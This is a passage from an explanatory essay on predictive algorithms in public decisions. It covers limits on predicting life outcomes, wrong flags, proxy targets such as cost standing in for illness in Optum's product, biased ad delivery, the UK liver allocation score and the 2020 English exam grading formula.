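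Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study to check whether the original six were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R*² was 0.03. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62), but the selected model's *R*² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a regression with a single variable.

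Life outcomes can be hard to predict even with data on far more than a few thousand families. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict who would have a child within three years, using Dutch government records on about 6 million people aged 18 to 45. The best model for these records found 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it picked out had one. Adding training examples beyond about 100,000 made little difference. Models that used a survey of fewer than 1,400 people did at least as well, largely because it asked whether they intended to have children.

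Newer kinds of model have not predicted better so far. One Dutch entry used a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, trained on sequences of life events, and another fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the two percentages above, while an older method that uses decision trees scored 0.59. Participants built these models in 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the latest models for tabular data, so current systems might do better. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy and put the highest achievable F1 for the government records at 0.88 to 0.96, which leaves room for improvement. But a more capable model would still have no data on facts that nobody recorded or events that had not happened yet.

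### Rare outcomes and wrongful flags

Many of the outcomes officials worry about are rare, so wrong flags are far more common than a model's accuracy suggests. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 will have the outcome, and that a model correctly flags 35 of them (70 percent) but wrongly flags 190 of the other 950 (20 percent). Of its 225 flags, 190 are wrong, or 84 percent. The model classifies 795 people correctly, fewer than the 950 it would get right by flagging nobody.

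In general, if *p* is the share of people who will have the outcome, *s* the share of those the model catches, and *w* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are wrong is

*w*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

If half the people had the outcome, only 22 percent of the same model's flags would be wrong. When 50 in 1,000 people have the outcome, *w* would have to fall from 20 percent to below 4 percent before most flags were right. A developer who reports *s* and *w* from one place therefore hasn't shown how often flags will be wrong in another, where the outcome may be more or less common.

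Real proposals can have similar figures. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues suggested predicting which older Americans would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, so that others could have the operation instead. Wang and colleagues point out that replacing the riskiest tenth of patients would have averted 10,512 futile operations but postponed 38,533 for people who would have lived, so the prediction would have been wrong for 79 percent of the patients it flagged. Whether such a figure is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A student whom a model wrongly flags may get tutoring she didn't need, but a defendant may go to jail.

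These errors become a source of bias when one group is screened more than another. Suppose an agency ran this model on 1,000 people in one group and 500 in another, and 5 percent of each group will have the outcome. It would wrongly flag about 190 people in the first group and 95 in the second. The 500 extra checks would catch about 17 more people who will have the outcome, but would wrongly flag about 95 more who won't.

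### Predictions that change what they predict

A decision about a person usually changes what happens to that person, and can make the prediction come true. In their defence of prediction, Kleinberg and colleagues compare some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind.

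Suppose that in each of two towns, 10 percent of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate and 15 percent at a higher rate, because the repayments are larger. A lender's model wrongly rates one town as riskier, so the lender charges its borrowers the higher rate. A year later, 15 percent of them have defaulted, compared with 10 percent in the other town. The records are accurate, so an auditor who compares the predictions with the results will conclude that the model was right. A new model trained on those records will probably repeat the mistake.

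A decision based on a prediction can help to bring about the predicted outcome. In the courts, for example, there is evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. The writer Virginia Eubanks argues that the Allegheny tool also helps to produce what it predicts, because a flag brings closer scrutiny of the family, which makes officials more likely to remove the child.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. One hospital model gave patients with asthma a low risk of readmission. They had done well because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that treated them as low-risk patients would have removed the care that kept their risk low. With a dropout warning, the aim is to prevent the predicted outcome. If the warning brings help that works, the student graduates and the warning looks like an error in the records. Accuracy is thus a poor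 guide to whether a system does any good, and finding out requires comparing similar people whom the organisation treated differently.

### Bail: when someone has to predict anyway

None of this shows that people would decide better without a model. The best-known evidence for algorithms concerns bail, where American judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that replacing judges with a model could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 40 percent, with no increase in crime and with smaller racial disparities. The model doesn't have to be very accurate to do this, only better than judges at ranking defendants by risk. Judges have to make that forecast anyway.

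This result is a strong argument against rejecting a model simply because its *R*² is low. But it is an estimate of what would happen, and it relies on assumptions about the defendants whom judges detained, because courts observe new crimes only by those who were released. The estimate is also for a model that makes the decisions, whereas judges who receive a score can ignore it. The result does not apply to every product either. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

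Comparing a judge with a model also leaves out other ways to reach the same goal. Wang and colleagues cite research that found that reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

### Better predictions or more help?

Prediction is easier to justify when the people it flags are offered help. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo used German records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay unemployed. About 15 percent were unemployed for more than a year. The model's *R*² was only 0.15, but an employment office that interviewed the 10 percent predicted to stay unemployed longest would have reached 28 percent of these long-term cases. Interviewing the top 25 percent would have reached 56 percent. Interviewing the same shares of jobseekers at random would have reached 10 and 25 percent.

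The next question for the office is whether to spend money on a better model or on more interviews. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Perdomo (2023), *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*:

prediction-access ratio = gain from screening slightly more people ÷ gain from slightly better predictions.

The gain here is the additional share of the worst-off people that the office finds. In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 when predictions are moderately good and the office can screen no more people than are in need, as is the case for most programmes. This means that more interviews help at least as much as an equal increase in *R*². Better prediction matters most when the existing model is almost useless, or when it is almost perfect and the office can screen as many people as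 are in need.

Equal steps in adding interviews and improving prediction may not cost the same, so the office should add interviews if their cost, divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction, is below the ratio. In the German data, reaching three quarters of the long-term unemployed would have meant screening about 40 percent of all jobseekers. The analysis assumes that a false positive does no harm, so it cannot justify detaining more people or opening more child-welfare investigations.

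Sometimes identifying the people at risk is not the main difficulty. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department began giving schools a dropout-risk score for each middle-school pupil. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied about 215,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that the scores ranked them well by risk. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with just under 70 percent of those labelled high-risk.

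To see whether the high-risk label helped, researchers compared pupils just on either side of its threshold, who should be alike in almost everything except the label. The label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points or so, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect may be zero. The lack of a clear effect may be partly because the label did not itself provide any help. The department gave schools no binding instructions on how to respond to a score, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

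The scores also contained a bias that a routine check could have missed. The system predicted each pupil's chance of graduating on time. Among pupils whose real chance was 80 percent, white pupils scored around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these white pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk. Yet the scores were more accurate for non-white pupils, so someone who compared accuracy by group might have found the result reassuring.

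Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done just as well by directing help to struggling schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and a pupil's individual record added little to the prediction once the school environment was known. They warn that this may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### What a deployer should show first

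A deployer first needs to establish that the action taken after a flag improves outcomes, by comparing flagged people with similar people who did not receive it. Wisconsin ran its system for about a decade without a large-scale study of this kind. A deployer who cannot make this comparison before launch could start in a few places and measure the effect there.

When a flag leads to a burden, such as detention or an investigation, the deployer should also show how many flags will be wrong in the population the system will be used on. It should report these figures separately for each group and account for how often the agency screens each group. Salganik and colleagues add that policymakers should check whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert, and whether any improvement is worth the cost. A rule with four variables is also much easier to contest than a model with thousands.

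Wang and colleagues' presumption against prediction is reasonable when an authority imposes burdens that people can't avoid. It is weaker for offers of help. They also accept that an agency that uses predictions to advertise holidays needs much less justification than a court. If a system fails these tests, decisions can be made in other ways. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to categories such as older people and health workers, and the public could understand and dispute the order. For research grants or college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, since nobody can reliably predict which of them will do best. They doubt that a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more.

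## How does a wrong target produce bias when the data are accurate?

Even when a flag brings only help, the help can go to the wrong people. A health system may want to offer extra care to its sickest patients, but illness is hard to measure with a single number, so many developers use medical costs as the target. Costs rise with illness, but they also depend on how much care a patient gets.

### A worked example

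Suppose that a patient's cost for the year is

cost = *k* × number of illnesses,

where *k* is what the health system spends on each illness. In group A, *k* is $2,000. In group B it is $1,500, because people in B live further from clinics and get less care when they are ill. A model predicts everybody's cost to the dollar, and a programme of extra help admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

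| Illnesses | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 (admitted) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 (admitted) | $9,000 (admitted) |

Patients in group A get in with four illnesses, but patients in group B need six. In general,

illnesses needed = threshold ÷ *k*,

rounded up to a whole number. For group B that is 8,000 ÷ 1,500, or 5.33, so a patient with five illnesses misses out while a healthier patient from group A gets a place.

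Better cost data can't help, because the model's predictions are already perfect. More records from group B would only confirm that its members cost $1,500 per illness. A lower threshold would admit more people from both groups, but B's patients would still need a third more illnesses than A's to qualify (before rounding). A separate threshold of $6,000 for group B would work. But to find that figure, the developer would have to measure how ill people are, and could then train the model to predict illness directly.

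### The cost-for-illness study

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in Optum's Impact Pro, one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues later examined. American hospitals used this commercial product to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

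The researchers had access to the product's scores, its inputs, its target and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All had insurance. The product used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year and excluded race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

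At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the gap in long-term blood sugar implied a 30 percent difference in mortality.

To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

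A real tool would probably not reach 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses that patients went on to have, which nobody can know when the prediction is made. It also brought in only Black patients, although some very sick white patients must have fallen below the threshold too.

Comparing selection rates alone would have missed the bias. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the threshold, so the product selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. But Black patients also had more chronic illnesses on average (1.9, compared with 1.2 for white patients), so their higher selection rate does not show that the product favored them.

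### Calibrated for cost but not for health

Whether the product passes a fairness test depends on the outcome the test uses. A score is *calibrated* across two groups for an outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups. If *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome, this means

E[*Y* | *R*, group A] = E[*Y* | *R*, group B].

The product did well when *Y* was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The gap at the 97th percentile shows that the product failed when *Y* was the number of chronic illnesses.

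The worked example explains why these results occur together. Patients with a predicted cost of *r* dollars have *r* ÷ *k* illnesses on average. If *k* differs between the groups, a score that is calibrated for cost can't also be calibrated for illness. The conference abstract *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019) therefore traces the bias to the algorithm's objective rather than the underlying data.

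In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients who also had the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty seeing a doctor because of transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own prejudices. Their data can't show how much each contributes.

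### What happened when the target changed

The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, again without race as an input, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic illnesses |
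|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The best argument for the original target is that the change made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital whose contracts make it bear part of its patients' costs. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, not by reducing spending overall. So even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to predict avoidable costs, and switching to that target raised the Black share by about half.

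The illness count is a proxy too. It gives arthritis and heart failure the same weight. Choosing patients by this count also assumes that the sickest benefit most from the programme, which may be false for people too ill for extra appointments to help.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

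The parent company, UnitedHealth Group, was more defensive in public. It said the study had confirmed that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). That was true, but the problem identified in the study was the choice to predict cost. The company said the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. New York's financial and health regulators told it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. In their letter, they called the results "unlawful in New York", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. There seems to be no public report of how the inquiry ended. The 84 percent reduction came from an experiment, and the 2019 paper mentions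 a corrected release only as a goal.

### How a target gets chosen

Cost was the obvious thing for developers to predict. In an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer pointed out that no dataset has a variable called "get sick". Evidence of sickness is spread across blood pressure readings, kidney tests, prescriptions and hospital stays, whereas cost is a single number that every insurer already has. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

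Passi and Barocas (2019) describe such a choice in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at an American company and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would stay as customers.

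CarCorp's staff had no shared definition of quality. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. Dealers had different rules, so the target became each dealer's decision, but few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp. The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to another. Based on market research and what people in the office believed, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the team redefined quality as a score above 500. The best models were only slightly better than chance at sorting people near that line, and the company halted the project.

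The two targets would have affected borrowers differently. A model of dealers' decisions would send most people to the dealer most likely to accept them, but it would also copy any prejudice in those decisions. A model of credit scores might introduce dealers to people they would not have considered before, but it would exclude everyone with a score below 500, including people whom some dealer would have financed. Passi and Barocas don't think either is clearly fairer. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which followed from the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business. Their account covers one unfinished project, though they saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

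Employers face the same difficulty when they define a "good" employee. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which a user decides how much memory, reasoning, attention and two other traits matter for a job. The user does this twice, and the program trains a model on each definition, using real people's results on cognitive tests. The two models often select very different proportions of men and women. Because users invent the definitions, the simulator shows that the choice of definition can affect who is selected, but not how any real employer has chosen.

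### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it on a large scale, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. It is harder to detect because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label it was trained on, such as costs. That test can show that the model predicts costs poorly for some group, but not that its users needed a prediction of something else.

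The same two researchers and four others give further examples in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organisations.

| Purpose of the tool | A: what it predicts or measures | B: what its users want to know | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A nurse's rating of urgency, and the resources the patient will use | Whether the patient needs immediate attention | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
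| Clinic scheduling | Any missed appointment | Appointments missed by choice | Some people find it harder to get to the clinic |
| Preventive care | A billing code for a disease | The start of the disease | Whether a disease gets a code depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
| Discharge from hospital | Physical mobility | Ability to live at home without help | The same loss of mobility is harder on people with little money |

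They say they saw this problem far more often in their work than models that have the right target but predict it inaccurately for some groups. Their experience comes from organisations that chose to work with them, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in general.

Removing race from the inputs is a poor remedy, as Impact Pro showed, because past spending carries much of the same information. Adding inputs can make the bias worse. Suppose that, in the worked example, each group makes up half the patients at every level of illness, and the model's only input is the number of illnesses. Its best estimate is $1,750 per illness, so every patient needs five illnesses to reach $8,000. If the developer adds last year's spending, the model can distinguish the groups and predict costs perfectly, but patients in group A again need four illnesses to reach $8,000 and patients in group B need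 six.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a general version of this. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the inputs a model already has and *Z* a possible new input. Suppose that, among people with the same *X*, higher values of *Z* go with higher values of *Y*′ but lower values of *Y*, or the reverse. Then adding *Z* to a model that predicts *Y*′ will make it worse at predicting *Y*. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with *Z*. The result also holds if *Z* is unrelated to *Y* among these people, as in the worked example, where spending adds no information about illness once the number of illnesses is known.

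They tested the idea on artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which mimic the hospital's data. Both models predicted cost. One used 128 inputs about current health, and the other added past costs, age, sex and race, for 150 inputs in all. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

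*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model that may have a similar problem. The model's significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

With the right target, however, race can be a useful input. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer gave the example of two women with no known family history of breast cancer, one white and one Black. The Black woman's relatives are more likely to have had undiagnosed cancers, so her family history is weaker evidence that her own risk is low. A screening model can't account for this difference if race isn't one of its inputs.

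### How to audit a target

An ordinary accuracy check can't detect a wrong target, so somebody has to state what the right one would be. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* describes roughly the following procedure.

1. Name the true goal. This means asking what decision the score informs, and then finding out exactly what the model predicts. In the guide's example, a manager describes a "risk engine" that predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that the target is next year's costs.
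2. Find a measure of the true goal that does not share the proxy's faults. For health needs, this might be the number of active chronic illnesses, together with blood tests and blood pressure.
3. Compare groups at equal scores. The auditor sorts people into bands by score and plots the average of the new measure in each band, with a separate line for each group. If one line is higher, people in that group have to be needier to get the same score. A statistical test at the threshold shows whether the gap could be due to chance.
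4. Retrain the model on the new measure, keep everything else the same, and repeat the comparison.

The third step needs data on group membership, which many organisations don't collect. Auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but these estimates are more reliable for groups than for individuals.

An auditor should also choose a comparison that suits the decision. Where places are limited, as in care management, each patient enrolled without needing help takes a place from one who does need it, so the auditor should compare the groups' average need at each score. In emergency triage, briefly checking someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing a heart attack may be fatal, so the auditor should compare how often the tool misses urgent cases in each group.

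The guide describes how its team did this at a large medical centre. The records had no column for whether a patient needed immediate attention, so the team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes. The team found that the existing triage system caught these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

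### When every measure is biased

The second step is the hardest, because a perfect measure of the true goal rarely exists. Even a count of chronic illnesses misses those of people who never saw a doctor. In the worked example, suppose doctors diagnose 90 percent of illnesses in group A and 80 percent in group B. Patients who score exactly $8,000 average 4 illnesses in A and 5.33 in B, but their records show 3.6 and 4.27. An auditor using those records finds a gap of 19 percent, when the true gap is 33 percent.

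The flawed count of recorded illnesses is still a much better target than cost. If the programme switched to it and set the threshold at 3.6, patients in group A would need 4 real illnesses on average to qualify, and patients in group B would need 4.5, down from 5.33 under the cost target. Waiting for a perfect measure would leave the larger bias in place.

Using several measures is safer only if they have different faults. Diagnoses and blood tests, for example, go wrong for fairly separate reasons. Arrest and conviction records share faults because courts rarely convict people the police haven't arrested. Both exaggerate crime in heavily policed areas, so an auditor who compares them may find nothing wrong.

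Sometimes an organisation can collect the missing measurements. One of the guide's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with badly controlled diabetes. A common method treats anyone without a high blood-sugar result as healthy, including people who were never tested. The partner instead trained a model only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. People who get tested may differ from those who don't, so the predictions could be wrong, but the home test results would reveal the errors.

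Asking the people concerned can also help. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Obermeyer and other researchers trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The model's predictions explained pain better than the grade did for all patients, and especially for Black patients. Obermeyer notes that the grading system dates from studies of English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s, all of them white men. Reported pain is subjective, but when a doctor is trying to relieve pain, it is closer to the goal than the grade is.

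For some goals, such as preventing crime, nobody can observe the true outcome even for a sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county to study whether a model that predicts arrests should take into account whether a past arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had no record of who really committed further offences, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model did better without the area if people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and better with it if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody can tell from the arrest records which assumption is true, but a developer can report how much the decision to include the area depends on it. If no plausible target reduces the bias enough, the guide's last resort is to stop using the model.

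## Which other objectives have put particular groups at a disadvantage?

The health-care product went wrong because cost is a poor measure of illness. But an objective can put a group at a disadvantage even when it measures exactly what its owner wants. For example, an advertiser who wants as many views as possible for the money may still be unhappy about who sees the advertisement. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) note that the mathematics alone can't show whether someone left a value out carelessly or on purpose. To judge that, one has to know who chose the objective, what they hoped it would do, and what else they could have chosen.

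### Advertisements that go to the cheapest audience

Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, report a field test of a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertisement ran in about 190 countries with settings that included men and women equally, but over 20 percent more men than women saw it. The women who saw it were at least as likely as the men to click on it, which is evidence against the explanation that the software learned to stop showing it to women because they ignored it. The gap also didn't follow how countries treat women in the labour market. The published version of *Algorithmic Bias?* attributes the gap to price, because younger women are an audience that advertisers prize and so cost more to reach.

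Social networks sell advertising space through auctions, and the platform's software spends each advertiser's budget where it buys the most views. Suppose that 6,000 views by men and 4,000 by women are for sale at one cent each, and that any further views cost two cents. A budget of $100 buys all the cheap views, so 60 percent go to men. An equal split would have bought about 4,670 views by each sex, which is 7 percent fewer views in total but nearly 670 more by women. This can happen even if nobody involved has any opinion about women in science, and better training data would not prevent it.

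In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought their own Facebook ads and found that both the budget and the content affected who saw them. With very small budgets, more than 55 percent of the audience were men, and with large ones more than 55 percent were women. This fits the auction explanation, because a large budget still has money left after the cheap views have been bought. They also advertised different jobs to the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the ads reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies.

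Users' reactions could have caused this, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with pictures that were almost completely transparent. These look blank to a person, but a computer can still read them. The audiences were still skewed, which means Facebook's software was predicting from the picture who would be interested. Those predictions may well have been accurate. If men click on lumber jobs more often, software with the objective of getting clicks will show the advertisement to men, and a woman who would have applied never learns about the job.

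Facebook first restricted advertisers, agreeing in a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups to stop them from targeting American housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. The settlement did not change the software that decides who sees each advertisement. It also ruled out the obvious remedy for the problem Lambrecht and Tucker found, which is a separate budget for advertising to women.

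Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, built a "variance reduction system" to change who is shown housing advertisements. The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts the bidding to narrow the gap. The settlement required the gap to be at most 10 percent by the end of 2023 in about 92 percent of the larger housing campaigns for sex, and in 81 percent of them for estimated race. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements.

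The settlement kept Meta's objective and added a constraint. Laufer and colleagues warn that an optimiser tends to do the bare minimum to satisfy a constraint, because nothing rewards it for going further. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the new system narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative the researchers designed reached more people in every group at a lower cost. An affordable remedy therefore seems to have existed, but the platform had little reason to look for one until it faced legal action.

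### A liver score that stops counting after five years

In 2013, Britain's transplant service set up a working group to find a better way to offer donated livers to adults. The service wanted the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The group recommended ranking patients by "transplant benefit". NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines this as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The service began ranking patients this way in March 2018.

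One might expect such a score to favour the young, who usually have more years to gain. But the formula leaves out everything after the first five years. A technical paper from NHS Blood and Transplant gives the calculation, which amounts to

score = expected days alive in the next five years with the liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and 2.5 years without one, while a 65-year-old would live 12 years with one and one year without. The younger patient gains 27.5 years and the older one 11. If only the first five years count, the younger patient's gain shrinks to 2.5 years and the older patient's to 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

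In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) calculated the score for 1,808 real patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, using artificial data for characteristics missing from the patients' records. The younger and older groups were equally ill on three standard measures of liver disease.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
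|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The figures with a transplant are almost the same because both are capped at five years (1,826 days). Nearly all the difference in the score comes from how soon the patients would die without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger ones had to reach the most urgent level of disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out the irony that the service had presented survival after the transplant as the main reason for the new score.

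Younger patients already waited longer under the old regional system. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. Under the new score, the gap between younger patients and those over 60 grew to 156 days. (The headline is misleading, since it is the gap that became about four times as large.)

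A patient group warned in 2015 that the five-year limit would undervalue younger patients. The developers chose five years because data for that period were "readily available" and longer records were not. The lack of longer records therefore led to the bad objective, but perfect five-year records would not have corrected it.

The score had another fault that did come from the data. It predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, and for about three years patients with liver cancer rarely received livers under it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers built separate models from two different sets of patients. The service revised the score in 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

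In reply to the complaints about age, the service's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to those most in need. The president of the British Transplantation Society, Krishna Menon, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. Both arguments are serious. Treating a patient who has nine months to live before one who has more than two years may save both, but that is a reason to rank by need, not by years gained. The score is officially defined as a balance of the two, and the limit removes most of that balance. Waiting also harms people who are too ill to work or sleep, and some become too ill for a successful operation.

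The scheme's effect on deaths is less clear than its defenders suggest. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who helped to develop the scheme, found that waiting-list deaths fell in the scheme's first two years. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6 to 12 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, which makes the comparison difficult.

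Narayanan and colleagues propose three remedies: collecting better data, adjusting the formula so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or ignoring age, which they like least. American and Eurotransplant programmes already allocate livers without giving priority by age. Counting all future years would need more guesswork and would probably disadvantage older patients instead.

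PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement with six other patient organisations, asked the service to use the longer records it now has and to consider quality of life. An official review then recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review's draft also called for a simpler score and an appeals process, which the scheme had lacked. Derek Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow.

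### Exam grades that had to look like last year's

In 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled summer exams in England, including the A-levels that decide many university places. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. This was meant to be fair to different year groups, by making an A in 2020 worth about as much to a university or employer as an A in 2019.

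Teachers gave every student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. If Ofqual had simply accepted these grades, about 38 percent of A-level entries would have received an A or A*, compared with 25 percent in 2019. It used a statistical formula instead, which involved no machine learning. For a large class, the formula worked roughly as follows:

1. Take the grades that the school's students got in that subject over the previous three years.
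2. Adjust them if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
3. Give out the resulting set of grades in the teachers' rank order.

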